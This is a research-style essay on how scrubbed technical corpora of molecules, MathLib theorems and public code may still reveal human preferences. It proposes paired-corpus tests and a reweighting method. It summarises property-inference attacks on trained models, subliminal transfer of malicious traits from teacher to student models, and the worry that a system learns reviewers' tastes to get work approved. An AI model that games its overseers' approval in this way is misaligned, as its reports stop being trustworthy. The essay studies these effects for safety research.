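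The notebooks are better evidence of habit than the database is. The students' reactions were inspired by the first published report of such compounds, and they cluster at the pH used in the literature, which is 8. The students had a recipe that worked and changed one thing at a time, so there is little reason to think they wanted that pH in particular.

Habit and preference reveal different things about people, which matters to anyone worried about human models. If chemists had copied each other's choices of amines at random, different amines would probably have become popular in a second run of history. The names of the popular amines would then be evidence of historical accidents, but almost no evidence of what people want. A system that assumed people wanted whatever was popular would form a false human model, which is not necessarily safer than no model. The copying itself is a fact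 about human social behaviour, but non-human chemists who read each other's papers would probably copy too.

An analyst with more information could try to separate the two. Dates would show whether an amine's later use followed its early lead. Comparing two communities of chemists with no contact would help more. Copying would tend to give them different favourites, whereas a shared preference, or a fact of chemistry the analyst had missed, would give them the same ones. Scrubbing removes dates and laboratory names, so the reader of a scrubbed corpus can see the imbalance but has much less evidence to explain it.

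### Molecules and the space they come from

Medicinal chemists' preferences and habits show in both the molecules they make and the reactions they use. Jia and colleagues summarise earlier analyses in which a disproportionately small number of scaffolds, the cores left when a chemist strips the side groups off molecules, accounts for most antimalarial molecules, and likewise for other drug candidates. In those analyses, a scaffold's popularity did not correlate with how easy it was to make or how active its molecules were. Chemists also tended to make new molecules that resembled their earlier ones, using a limited set of reactions.

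The large number of antimalarials in a list is probably a trace of people's wish to be rid of malaria. The concentration on a few scaffolds within that group looks more like habit, though not always, because chemists who know that chloroquine works have a good reason to try its relatives first. An inspector who measured only how unevenly the scaffolds were distributed would mix these causes together, and might find a larger trace in a field where chemists often copy each other than in one where people care more about the problem.

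Far more molecules could exist than any list contains. Alkanes, the simplest organic molecules, are made of carbon and hydrogen with only single bonds and no rings. Ten carbon atoms can be joined in 75 different ways to make an alkane, 20 in 366,319 ways, and 30 in more than 4.1 billion, though some of the heavily branched arrangements would be too crowded to hold together. The count for 30 carbon atoms is far larger than the many millions of molecules in public chemistry databases, and it excludes molecules with rings, double bonds or other elements.

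Comparing a real list with every molecule a chemist could draw makes nearly every molecule on the list look deliberately chosen. In the malaria world, 0.4% of the listed molecules have chloroquine's core. Suppose the core appears in one in a billion drawable molecules, but in 0.2% of the molecules a laboratory could make in a few steps from ingredients already for sale. The core is then four million times as common on the list as among the drawable molecules, but only twice as common as among the makeable ones.

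Neither figure measures interest in malaria. The four million mostly reflects chemistry, because chemists can't make most drawable molecules with reasonable effort. The factor of two is probably too small. Suppliers sell ingredients that past chemists wanted, and some of those chemists were working on malaria, so the reference distribution already contains part of the preference the analyst is trying to measure. The right comparison is with the world where nobody treats malaria, but no real catalogue has a counterpart to that world's four records in 100,000.

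### Theorems and compression

For mathematics, the items that could have existed are all the valid deductions from a set of axioms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* uses a deliberately trivial example to show how fast they multiply. The example starts with some provable statements and, at each step, joins every pair from the previous step with the word "and". Ignoring small factors, ten statements become 100, then 10,000, and after five steps about 10³². All of them are provable, but almost none are worth reading. Because there are infinitely many valid deductions, no probability distribution can give them all the same chance. A reference distribution for theorems must therefore favour some over others, usually the shorter ones, before anyone looks at human choices.

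*Compression is all you need* holds that human mathematics is the part of formal mathematics that nested definitions can shorten. It claims that the number of valid expressions grows exponentially with length, while the number of human ones grows only polynomially. On this view, human mathematics' share of the whole shrinks towards zero as expressions get longer.

To test this, the paper compares two simple models of an expression. In the first, the order of the symbols does not matter, so an expression is just a count of each symbol. A few abbreviations, spaced out like ten, a hundred and a thousand, shorten every large expression enormously. In the second, order matters, as it seems to in a formal proof, and some expressions shrink by no more than a constant factor even with many more abbreviations.

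The test data come from the October 2025 version of MathLib, which has 463,661 definitions, lemmas, theorems and other elements. In the paper, an element's depth is the number of layers of definition between it and the primitive terms. Its wrapped length is the number of tokens in the element as written, and its unwrapped length is the number of primitive terms after every reference is replaced by its full definition. For example, if "ten" means ten ones and "hundred" means ten tens, then "hundred" has a depth of 2, a wrapped length of about 10 and an unwrapped length of 100.

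Median wrapped length hardly changes with depth, staying between roughly 50 and 120 tokens down to a depth of about 300. Unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer. The largest unwrapped length, for a statement in algebraic geometry, is about 10¹⁰⁴ terms, and one element seven tokens long unwraps to 10⁴⁸ terms. This pattern fits the model in which order does not matter and a few abbreviations provide most of the shortening. It does not fit any version of the other model that the paper considers.

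The study compared MathLib with models of formal mathematics, not with a sample of deductions that nobody wanted, and such a sample could show the same pattern. Suppose a program builds the silly "and" statements and names each one. Every definition then has the same short wrapped length, because it joins two named statements, and the unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer, as in MathLib. The pattern shows that a person or program built the library by reusing its parts, but not that the parts were worth having.

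The paper partly concedes this for a related measure. It proposes ranking a theorem as more interesting if its statement is short and its proof is long, but describes an endless family of logical curiosities that would score extremely well. Compressibility still excludes a great deal. As far as computer scientists know, proving that no assignment of true and false satisfies a complicated logical formula generally requires checking a number of cases that grows exponentially with the formula's size, and no set of definitions would shorten the work.

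The MathLib measurements also support the view that any reasoner with limited memory, human or not, would keep to compressible mathematics. Unwrapped length doubles with each layer, so a billionfold gain in speed would let a reasoner drop only about 30 layers (2³⁰ is about a billion). The deepest parts of MathLib would still need most of their layers.

The typical length of 50 to 120 tokens might reveal more about people, if human memory keeps the pieces short. The choice of subjects could also identify us. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* allows that some theorems may be important because of their place among all deductions, and others for reasons peculiar to people as biological and social creatures, including the demands of their science and engineering. It compares mathematics with evolution, where natural law constrains the history of life but many features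 could have turned out differently.

The same essay suggests a thought experiment to measure the difference. Two groups of mathematicians can each ask an oracle which statements are provable, but they can't talk to each other. The experiment would test whether their mathematics stays similar or drifts apart indefinitely. If it stays similar, the choice of theorems is little evidence of who chose them. Nobody can run this experiment with minds that share no history, and two human groups would share a schooling and a species even if they never spoke.

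### Mathematics and tooling in MathLib

Formal libraries complicate the measurement in another way, because software writes part of their structure. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) mapped 308,129 of the library's named items and 8.4 million links between them, where a link means that one item uses another. The compiler had inserted 74.2% of the links. When a mathematician writes *a* + 0 = *a*, for instance, the proof language Lean adds references to its definitions of addition and of numerals. Another tool generates theorems about addition from matching ones about multiplication, and it accounts for 18,659 pairs.

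An analyst who counted how often each theorem is used, as one would with amines, would therefore learn a lot about Lean. The second most used item in the library is the rule that everything equals itself, with 69,580 citations. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a famous result about remainders in division, is not in the top 100. Li and colleagues separate the most heavily used items into parts of the language, such as equality and automatic conversions between types of number, and mathematical concepts, such as the real numbers, categories and topological spaces. The language parts are a trace of the people who designed Lean, and only the mathematical concepts reveal much about what mathematicians chose to study.

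They also compared how contributors organise the library with how its results depend on each other. They used normalised mutual information, which is zero when two groupings are unrelated and one when they are identical. File layout and naming agree fairly well, at 0.71, but agreement with groups found from the logical links alone is only 0.34. Scrubbing would delete the file names and labels but keep the links, because proofs need them. A reader of the scrubbed library could therefore recover some, but far from all, of the subject divisions its contributors had in mind.

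One possible human trace survives the separation. Proofs reuse some results tens of thousands of times, but the number of premises in any single proof stays within bounds, which Li and colleagues attribute to the limits of human thinking. That is plausible, though their data come from a library that people wrote with automated help, and they had no independently produced library to compare it with. They suggest examining libraries built in other proof languages, which would help distinguish features of mathematics from features of Lean but would not show which features come from people.

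Even basic quantities depend on what the analyst counts as an item. Li and colleagues find that the longest chain of dependencies between named items in MathLib has 84 links, whereas *Compression is all you need* reports a depth of about 300 for a version less than four months older. The two studies used different tools to extract links and included different elements, which probably explains most of the gap. Neither study compares the number of theorems in each branch of mathematics with a reference distribution, which would be the closest equivalent to the counts of amines. *Compression is all you need* acknowledges that MathLib covers mathematics unevenly and that its contributors' choices partly shape it.

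### What public code is for

Programs should reveal human purposes more directly than crystals do, because people usually write them to get something done. *Topic modeling of public repositories at scale using names in source code* (2017) counted more than 18 million public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in October 2016, excluding empty projects and those marked as copies of others. It sorted them by topic automatically, using the names programmers had given to things in their code. Scrubbing replaces those names with numbered labels, so this method would fail on a scrubbed corpus, even though the mix of purposes would still be there.

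Some of the trace would be visible in what the programs compute. A program that adds a day to the calendar every fourth year, except in three of every four century years, has to contain the numbers 4, 100 and 400 or something equivalent. Scrubbing can't remove them without breaking the program. A reader can tell from one such program that somebody needed a calendar for a particular planet, and can tell how often people need one by counting such programs in the corpus.

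Other studies sorted smaller sets of projects by hand. *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018) sorted the 5,000 projects with the most stars into six domains. Users give stars to projects they like or want to follow. *Automatically Categorising GitHub Repositories by Application Domain* (2022) trained a classifier on 5,000 projects labelled by hand as application software, system software, web libraries, other libraries, software tools or documentation. These categories describe a project's place in the software industry more than its purpose, so a library for drawing maps and one for calculating drug doses could fall under the same heading.

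*From Academia to Software Development* (2019) comes closer to measuring what programs are for. Among projects whose comments cite academic papers, 21% were for scientific applications, 18% for machine learning and 12% for operating systems or networks, while 28% fitted none of the study's categories. But few programmers cite papers, so these figures are little evidence about public code in general. A list of the most starred projects has a similar problem, because it reflects both what people chose to write and what many others approved of. Leaving out copied projects has the opposite effect, because it removes some of the imitation that made the amine counts so uneven. An analyst could get quite different shares for the same purpose by counting projects, copies, stars or lines of code.

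None of these counts compares public code with the programs that people could have written. Imagine a very small language in which every program is one formula, built from the input *x* and exactly 20 operations, each an addition, subtraction or multiplication. It allows about 2 × 10¹⁹ programs, roughly a trillion for every project in the 2016 count, and real languages allow far more. Most of these formulas are pointless, and many give the same results as others.

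Because many different programs do the same thing, the reference distribution can count either texts or behaviours, and the results differ even in a tiny language. If each program is a single addition or multiplication, and each of its two inputs is either 0 or *x*, there are eight programs. Four always return 0, two return *x*, one returns 2*x* and one returns *x*². The probability that a program always returns 0 is therefore one half if every text is equally likely, but one quarter if every behaviour is.

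Suppose a quarter of the programs in a corpus return 0. An analyst who counts behaviours finds no sign of human choice, while one who counts texts concludes that people avoid useless programs. Behaviours seem the better unit for revealing what people want from their computers, since nobody cares which of four texts produces a zero. But behaviours are much harder to count, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same.

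## Testing what a learner can infer from the selection

An analyst with catalogues, success rates and a reference distribution may find a trace of human choice that a machine learner never uses, perhaps because the learner has no concept of illness. Experimenters could find out how much a learner infers by making corpora in which they control who or what chooses the problems.

### Two corpora from two choosers

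The most direct test has two simulated choosers select from the same pool of items. Suppose the pool holds a million molecules that a laboratory could make, and each chooser picks 100,000 of them. The experimenters write one to favour molecules that might treat malaria and the other to favour dyes. The pool and the chemistry are the same for both, so any systematic difference between their lists comes from what they were written to favour. The experimenters scrub both lists with the same program and shuffle the records.

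The experimenters then train a model on each list, starting from random weights because a model already trained on human text could carry over information about malaria. Two networks trained on the same list will differ by chance, so they repeat the choosing and the training until they have, say, 100 models from each chooser. They give an inspector 160 of the models to study, each labeled with its chooser, and ask which chooser made the list used to train each of the other 40.

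The inspector can work from outputs, for instance by sampling molecules from each model and counting how many contain chloroquine's core, or use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states. An inspector who guessed would get about 20 of the 40 models right, and 27 or more right only about 2% of the time.

As a control, the experimenters repeat the whole test with two choosers who want the same things. If the inspector still does better than chance, something else must distinguish the two groups of models, such as a difference in the length of the lists or records that all the models on one side share.

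Success in this test would be weaker evidence than it seems, because an inspector who knows about malaria can recognize the surplus of antimalarials in a model's outputs even if the model has learned only that one ring system is common.

To test whether a model has inferred anything about the chooser, the experimenters can withhold some of the chooser's work. Suppose the malaria chooser also commissions programs that simulate mosquito populations, and the dye chooser commissions programs that simulate light falling on cloth. The experimenters train each model on its chooser's molecules and the same neutral set of programs, then measure the probability each model assigns to the withheld simulations. If models trained on antimalarials assign the mosquito programs a higher probability than the other models do, they have linked the molecules to something beyond chemistry. A model trained from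 scratch would probably fail this test, because no record connects the two subjects. The experimenters could then add connecting records a few at a time to see how many the model needs to make the link.

The experimenters could also train a probe to predict what the chooser would approve of. But they would have to supply the chooser's approvals as training labels, and a flexible probe might learn the chooser's tastes from those labels alone. Running the same probe on models trained on the other chooser's list would show how much of its success comes from the labels.

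Experimenters know exactly what interests simulated choosers have, but these choosers may be much cruder than people. Real communities of chemists are more realistic, but they differ in equipment, training and money as well as interests. None of the studies discussed below includes the whole test on scrubbed technical data, though several include parts of it.

### Recovering facts about training data from a trained model

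Computer security researchers have studied the inspector's half of the test for more than a decade. They call it distribution inference, or property inference, and they try to recover a general fact about the training data, such as the proportion of women in it, from the trained model alone. Suri and Evans describe it as a game in which a trainer secretly picks one of two distributions, draws a dataset from it and trains a model. The adversary sees the model and guesses which distribution the trainer used.

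The paired-corpus test is the same game, with each distribution produced by a person's choice of problems. *SoK* (2022), a survey of privacy attacks on machine learning, describes a version even closer to this test, in which the training data is a mixture of distributions, one for each person who may have contributed. The adversary knows what a person's data is generally like, but not the actual records, and tries to work out whether that person took part.

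Suri and Evans trained 1,000 target models per distribution. For their most computationally intensive attack, they trained another 800 models per distribution, then a network that used a model's weights to predict which distribution it was trained on. That network had to ignore the order of the neurons in a layer, because two models can do the same computation with their neurons arranged differently. A much simpler attack tested each model on fresh data from both distributions and picked the distribution on which the model was more accurate. The attacks that needed little computation often did as well as the most intensive one.

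As controls, they gave the trainer and the adversary separate data, drew new random samples for the datasets and kept all the datasets the same size. They could match the accuracies reported in earlier work when they followed its looser designs, but accuracy fell significantly under their own design. Without these precautions, an inspector or a paired-corpus test might detect something other than the property in question.

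To compare attacks, Suri and Evans convert each attack's accuracy into the number of training records an ideal observer would need to see to do equally well. If a feature appears in 50% of records in one distribution and 52% in the other, 95% accuracy corresponds to about 42 records. By the same formula, an inspector who could tell models of the two malaria lists apart 95% of the time would have learned as much as an ideal observer would from about 420 records.

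When an attack only had to tell two distributions apart, the leaks were mostly small. The typical leak about the proportion of women was equivalent to 0.2 of a record for networks that predicted income from census data, and 6.2 records for networks that estimated age from X-rays of hands. The largest leak of this kind, 30.6 records, came from networks that used citations to sort computer science papers by subject, where the attack inferred the average number of links per paper. This dataset is the closest of those tested to technical data, but the average number of links reveals little about what computer scientists want. Attacks that directly estimated a proportion extracted more. For the proportion of women, their leaks were equivalent to an average of 8.8 records for the census networks and 269.4 for the X-ray networks.

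These figures are lower bounds, since a better attack might find more. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* introduced an attack that compares models' predictions. This attack raised earlier estimates of leakage on several datasets, and in most settings it beat the best attack that uses the weights. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) adds that models can leak in several distinct ways and constructs an example of each. So if an inspector couldn't tell two choosers apart, that would be only modest evidence that the models had learned nothing about them.

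How much a model leaks also depends on what it is trained to predict. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned language models on 6,500 patient-doctor conversations, of which 30%, 50% or 70% involved female patients. They then had each model generate new conversations and measured the share with female patients. This share differed from the share in the training data by about one percentage point on average when a Llama 3 model had learned to predict the whole conversation, and by about 14 points when it had learned to predict only the doctor's answers.

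If this carries over to scrubbed data, a system trained to generate plausible molecules would leak more than one trained to predict a melting point from a given structure. Predicting melting points depends less on learning how common each kind of structure is, though the system may still become more accurate on the kinds most common in its training data.

Huang and colleagues also asked the models directly for the percentage. The Llama 3 models that had learned whole conversations were wrong by about 13 points on average, and were most accurate when the true figure was 50%, as they would be if they were guessing about half. But when the same models generated conversations, they reproduced the true proportion almost exactly. A model's behaviour can therefore reflect a fact about its training data that the model can't state, so asking the model directly would not reveal it.

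A model's outputs can also mislead, because later training that changes them may hide a proportion that the model has still learned. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) presents alignment, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, as a defence against property inference attacks. A paired-corpus test should therefore examine models before any such training.

### Recognising chemists from their molecules

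Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, come closest to running this test on technical data. They used ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured biological effects, and linked each molecule to the authors who reported it. They kept 1,815 authors, each with more than 30 publications and more than 600 molecules, and trained a classifier to name the author from a molecule's structure alone. The classifier's input was 2,048 bits recording which small arrangements of atoms the molecule contains, so a scrubbed list of structures would supply all of its input.

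Blevins and Quigley tested the classifier on molecules whose scaffolds were absent from the training set, so it couldn't succeed just by matching close variants. A guess counted as correct if it named any author of the paper. The classifier's first guess was correct for 27% of molecules, and at least one of its first five guesses was correct for 60%. Guessing from how often each author appears would have been correct for 0.03% with one guess and 0.15% with five.

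The classifier shows that a simple learner with no prior knowledge of people can detect human traces in molecular structure. However, Blevins and Quigley supplied the authors' identities as labels. A system trained on a scrubbed list would have no such labels, and nothing to indicate that a cluster of similar molecules came from one laboratory.

The results also mix habit with choice of problem. Blevins and Quigley use "chemist style" to cover both the building blocks a laboratory prefers and the proteins it tries to affect. The classifier could recognise a group by a favourite reaction, which reveals little about what the group wants, or by the fact that it makes molecules against one parasite, which reveals something about its purpose.

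Blevins and Quigley also tried to predict whether a molecule would act on a given protein. They gave one model only the protein's identity and the classifier's list of probable authors. It scored 0.652, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A model given the molecular structure instead of the author list scored 0.656, no real improvement given how much scores varied between trials. Blevins and Quigley conclude that models can predict activity largely by inferring what chemists were trying to do.

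That conclusion seems too strong. The list of probable authors is computed from the molecule's structure and preserves most of the structural information. When Blevins and Quigley tried to recover individual bits of the structural description from the author list, simple classifiers typically scored about 0.9 on the same scale. So the activity model may have been predicting activity from the molecule's structure, re-encoded as a list of authors. Blevins and Quigley take the same finding as evidence that medicinal chemists work within a narrow range of styles, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

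Their data would be a good starting point for a paired-corpus test of real people's choices. Experimenters could divide the authors into those who mostly worked on parasites and those who mostly worked on cancer, train models from scratch on each group's scrubbed molecules, and use a random division as the control.

### Inferring wants from the state of a room

A learner without labels would have to use the finished corpus to infer what the people behind it wanted. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that makes this kind of inference from a single observation. In the paper's main example, a robot arrives in a room with an intact vase in the middle. Its operator, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase. Alice has been moving about in the room for some time, and she would probably have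 broken the vase by now if she didn't care about it. The robot therefore infers that she wants the vase intact and walks around it.

For each candidate set of wants θ, the algorithm calculates how probable the observed state *s*₀ would be by adding up every past that could have led to it:

*P*(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ *P*(past, *s*₀ | θ), summed over all possible pasts.

The method then favours the preferences that make the observed state most probable. A reader of technical data would need the same likelihood, *P*(*D* | *H* = *h*), with the corpus in place of the room and the facts about the people who chose the problems in place of θ.

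Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. In one, the robot avoided the vase. In another, it started harvesting apples without instructions because it found two apples in a basket. The researchers had to supply a good deal of information to get these results, and someone reading a list of molecules would need an equivalent for each piece of that information.

| What Shah and colleagues supplied | Equivalent for a list of molecules |
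|---|---|
| How each action changes the room | How often each attempted synthesis succeeds |
| Features Alice might care about, such as broken vases | Features chemists might care about, such as treating malaria |
| A rule for how Alice acts on her wants | How chemists turn a need into a choice of molecules |
| How long Alice has been acting | How many syntheses chemists have attempted |
| Where Alice started, or a range of possibilities | Which molecules were available before the chemists began |
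| How plausible each set of wants is beforehand | How common each interest is among possible choosers |

The rule for Alice's behaviour is that she chooses almost at random between options of similar value and nearly always takes an option that is much better. This rule is a small, handwritten model of a human, so the algorithm starts with some of the information about people that scrubbing is meant to keep out.

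A system trained on a large corpus of chemistry could learn some of the rest, such as which kinds of molecule are hard to make. It is much less clear how it would learn the feature "treats malaria", or the idea that somebody was choosing. Shah and colleagues note that without knowing how the environment works, it is hard to tell whether people caused a given feature of it.

Mistakes in these assumptions change what the algorithm infers. When the researchers gave it a figure for how long Alice had been acting that was much too high, it inferred that she cared little about apples, since she could have collected many more in that time. Four hundred antimalarials would likewise suggest a stronger interest in malaria if chemists had attempted a few thousand syntheses rather than millions. In a world with a toy train, the algorithm could barely distinguish whether Alice wanted to keep the train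 running or disliked the batteries she had used up. It is similarly difficult to separate preference from habit in the choice of amines.

Some wants leave no evidence. When the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's known starting point and her goal, the algorithm inferred nothing about the vase, and the robot broke it. Shah and colleagues also point out that the algorithm would not infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because the oxygen is there for other reasons. Similarly, a corpus of technical data can reveal a need that people had to work on, such as a treatment for malaria, but not one that was already met without their work.

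What people didn't do can still be informative if the reader knows they had the opportunity to do it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that sees an unworn carpet on a convenient route and can infer that people avoid walking on it. If no chemist had made some useful molecule, a reader who knew it was easy to make could similarly infer that chemists avoided making it.

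### Learners that had already read about people

A language model can use what it learned from human text to explain a pattern, which a system trained only on scrubbed data can't do. Huang and colleagues' language models had been trained on human text before the experiment began, as had the models in all the studies below. Blevins and Quigley's classifier had not, and neither had Suri and Evans's networks, although one group of those started from a network already trained on images. Shah and colleagues' algorithm had not been trained on text either, but they built a model of the human into it.

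Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can infer a fact that no single training example reveals. They gave five cities meaningless names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 further on the distances and directions between these cities and others at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It also picked out a typical food of the place more often than chance. It did this without examples in the question or writing out its reasoning.

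The city experiment shows how much a model can infer from scattered clues and why prior knowledge matters. GPT-3.5 could identify City 50337 as Paris because it had read about Paris. A model trained from scratch on the same distances might place the city correctly on a map, but it could not name a French dish. For a scrubbed corpus, the corresponding step is to infer a disease, and the people who suffer from it, from a cluster of similar molecules.

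Their experiment with coins is closer to the selection signal, because the evidence lies only in how often something happens. They trained some models on flips of a coin that landed heads 70% of the time and others on flips of one that did so 80% of the time. A single flip is weak evidence of which coin it is. It provides about 0.027 nats on average, nearly twice as much as a record in the malaria list. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that telling the coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not accurate when asked for the bias directly, but those trained on the 80% coin gave more probability to the answer 0.8. The researchers used these probabilities to sort the models by coin, and did so correctly for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4. So a language model can accumulate evidence that is too weak to see in any single record, though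 here the coin was named and the model was asked about its bias.

The task was harder when the training data didn't name what the models had to infer. In another experiment, the training examples came from a mixture of two arithmetic functions, and nothing indicated that there were two or what they were. The models identified the pair more often than chance, but still did poorly. The people who chose the problems in a corpus are also unnamed in it, and they are much more complicated to infer than two functions.

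In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought models were unlikely to show this ability where it would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task on which they compared the two, and both models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of what a current model would infer. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this work and reports that language models use facts stated earlier in their training to interpret examples they see later. A scrubbed system would see the examples first, and would see facts about people only if developers later let it read about them.

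Another result shows a trait passing through data that looks clean, and it is easy to mistake for evidence about selection. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes experiments by Alex Cloud and colleagues, later published in *Nature*. The researchers adjusted a "teacher" model to favour owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl. Students of teachers that gave malicious answers were also more likely to give such answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

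The effect appears to come from similarity between the two networks. According to Scientific American, it occurred only when teacher and student were very similar underneath, for example when both were adjusted versions of the same model. Training the student to match the teacher's numbers moves its internal weights towards the teacher's, and its other behaviour changes with them. The student does not have to infer anything about owls from the numbers. The model that generated the numbers could not identify those associated with a trait better than chance. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering left some related references in. Cloud's team accept this is possible but say they found the effect without such references.

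This mechanism operates between neural networks with related weights, so it can't carry the interests of chemists who chose to study malaria into a system trained on their molecules. It could matter if developers had a language model write the technical problems and then trained a close relative of that model on them. Inspecting the problems individually would not rule out a transfer of traits, but starting the new system from unrelated random weights probably would.

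Experiments on taste in mathematics suggest that even a learner with plenty of human text may form an incomplete picture of what people value. In *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), 63 people with some mathematical background rated 18 problems from 0 to 100 for interest. Most of the problems were taken or adapted from American school competitions. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

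The models' average ratings followed the human averages fairly well. Depending on the model, they accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation between problems, while one half of the human participants accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's ratings. (One of the 18 problems was "What is 28 + 13?", which probably makes agreement look easier than it is.)

No model matched the spread of human ratings as closely as one half of the human group matched the other. Mishra and colleagues measured how many points, on average, each of a model's ratings would have to move to reproduce the human spread for the same problem. The two human halves differed by 9.5 points, and the closest model, Mistral 7B, differed from the human group by 12.4. It was the only model whose margin of error overlapped the human one. The other eleven ranged from 15.6 to 21.9. Most models also gave a much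 narrower range of answers than people did when asked how much qualities such as elegance contribute to a problem's interest. The reasoning models among them rated problems as interesting almost exactly in proportion to difficulty, whereas people's ratings of the two were only moderately related.

If models that have read a vast amount of human writing match people's tastes this loosely, a system that has seen only which theorems people proved seems unlikely to do better. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Mishra and colleagues asked each model for its own ratings, not for a prediction of how 63 people would differ. A model that could predict wide disagreement might still give much the same rating every time. When the researchers pooled the ratings of four models, the difference from the human spread fell to 9.07 points, about the same as between two halves of the human group,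 so some of the mismatch comes from how uniform each model's answers are.

An accurate estimate of the average judgement may also be enough to cause the harm that Kumar and Garrabrant feared. To get its work approved, a system needs a rough estimate of what reviewers like, but often doesn't need to estimate how much they disagree. A test for human models in a scrubbed system should therefore score how well the system predicts both the average and the spread of the chooser's judgements.

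## Reweighting the corpus

A developer who finds a selection signal in a corpus can try to weaken it by changing how much each record counts in training. Survey researchers do the same when too many retired people answer a questionnaire. They give retired people's answers less weight and everyone else's more, until retired people's share of the weighted sample matches their share of the population. With a scrubbed corpus, the developer weights the records to match the reference distribution instead.

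Let *p*(*x*) be the share of the corpus that people gave to records of type *x*, and *q*(*x*) that type's share of the reference distribution. Importance weighting gives each record the weight *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), so the type's share of the weighted corpus is *p*(*x*) × *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) = *q*(*x*). If the corpus is the malaria world's list and the reference distribution is the list from the world without malaria, each of the 400 records with chloroquine's core gets a weight of 0.01, and together they count as four records.

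### Fitting the weights

The developer first has to estimate *p*. Counting how often each amine appears works because the same amine turns up in many structures. In a list where every molecule appears once, counting molecules would give each the same share, so the developer has to count something broader, such as scaffolds.

The alternative is to estimate the ratio *q*/*p* directly. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023) describes survey software that does this with propensity scores, estimates of how likely a person with given characteristics is to be in the sample. To adapt the method, a developer could mix the corpus with an equal number of records drawn from the reference distribution and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a certain kind of record an 80% chance of coming from the corpus, that kind is four times as common there as in the reference distribution,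 and its weight is 0.25. This requires reference records, so the developer must already have chosen *q*.

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) describes two usual ways to apply the weights. The developer can multiply each record's training loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) by the record's weight, or can draw a new corpus in which heavily weighted records are more likely to appear.

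The last step is to check the balance. Sarig and colleagues' software compares the sample with the target population before and after weighting, and calculates how much precision the weighting loses. A developer could make the same comparison for ring counts, molecular weights or proof lengths. A stricter check is to train a new classifier to tell the weighted corpus from the reference records. It should do no better than chance. Both checks cover only the features that somebody supplied.

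### What equal shares would cost the amine data

The metal oxide crystals that Jia and colleagues counted are a good worked example because a few amines dominate them. Suppose a developer wants each of the 415 amines to have an equal share of the corpus.

| | 70 most common amines | Other 345 amines |
|---|---|---|
| Structures | 3,947 | 1,063 |
| Share of the corpus (*p*) | 78.8% | 21.2% |
| Share if all amines were equal (*q*) | 16.9% | 83.1% |
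| Average weight (*q*/*p*) | 0.21 | 3.92 |

A structure with one of the less common amines now counts about 18 times as much as one with a popular amine. Any average calculated from the weighted corpus therefore depends mostly on 1,063 structures, and an oddity in one of them does more damage. The effective sample size measures this loss as the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

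*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The weights add up to 5,010, and their squares add up to 3,947 × 0.214² + 1,063 × 3.918², or about 16,500. Dividing 5,010² by 16,500 gives an effective sample size of about 1,520, so equalising the amines reduces the data's precision by roughly 70%.

The true figure must be lower, because this calculation gives every amine in a group the same weight. To equalise the amines exactly, the developer has to set each one's weight according to its own count. The effective sample size is then 415 times the harmonic mean of the counts, which small counts pull down sharply. If half of the 345 less common amines appeared in one structure each, the figure would fall to about 830. It can't fall below 415, since every amine appears at least once. Jia and colleagues note that some structures contain several amines. One weight per structure can't adjust two amines independently, so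 exact equality may be impossible.

The stronger the signal being removed, the more reweighting reduces the effective sample size. *MDRefine* (2024), which presents software for fitting molecular simulations to experiments, points out that effective sample size and entropy have the same form but use different kinds of average. The effective sample size therefore can't exceed the number of records times *e*⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the KL divergence of the reference distribution from the corpus. For the two groups of amines, *K* is about 0.88 nats, so the effective sample size is at most 2,090 records. Removing a signal of 5 nats per record would leave the equivalent of at most 34 records.

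Raising the weight of rare records shrinks the effective sample much more than lowering the weight of common ones. Reducing the 400 antimalarials to the weight of four would lose only about 400 of the malaria list's 100,000 records. But a materials dataset discussed later in this section has only five crystals of the least symmetrical kind among 2,953. Giving that kind a one-seventh share would mean counting each of those five crystals 84 times, which would reduce the effective sample size to 231 at most.

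Even these figures may overstate the effective size of the weighted corpus. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the formula rests on several approximations that fail even in toy examples. It gives one number for all purposes, although the same weights can work well for estimating one quantity and disastrously for another. It also depends only on the weights. After resampling, these are all equal, so the formula returns the full number of records even if they are all copies of the same one.

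### What the weights leave in place

A weight multiplies what is in the corpus, so it cannot add an item that is missing. Jia and colleagues bought 12 amines that did not appear in the crystal database. If the reference distribution gives those amines any share, the ratio *q*/*p* has a zero denominator, and no weight can supply the missing crystals. Sarig and colleagues describe the same problem in a survey meant to cover North America that questioned only people in the United States. No amount of information about the respondents is likely to make them represent Canada.

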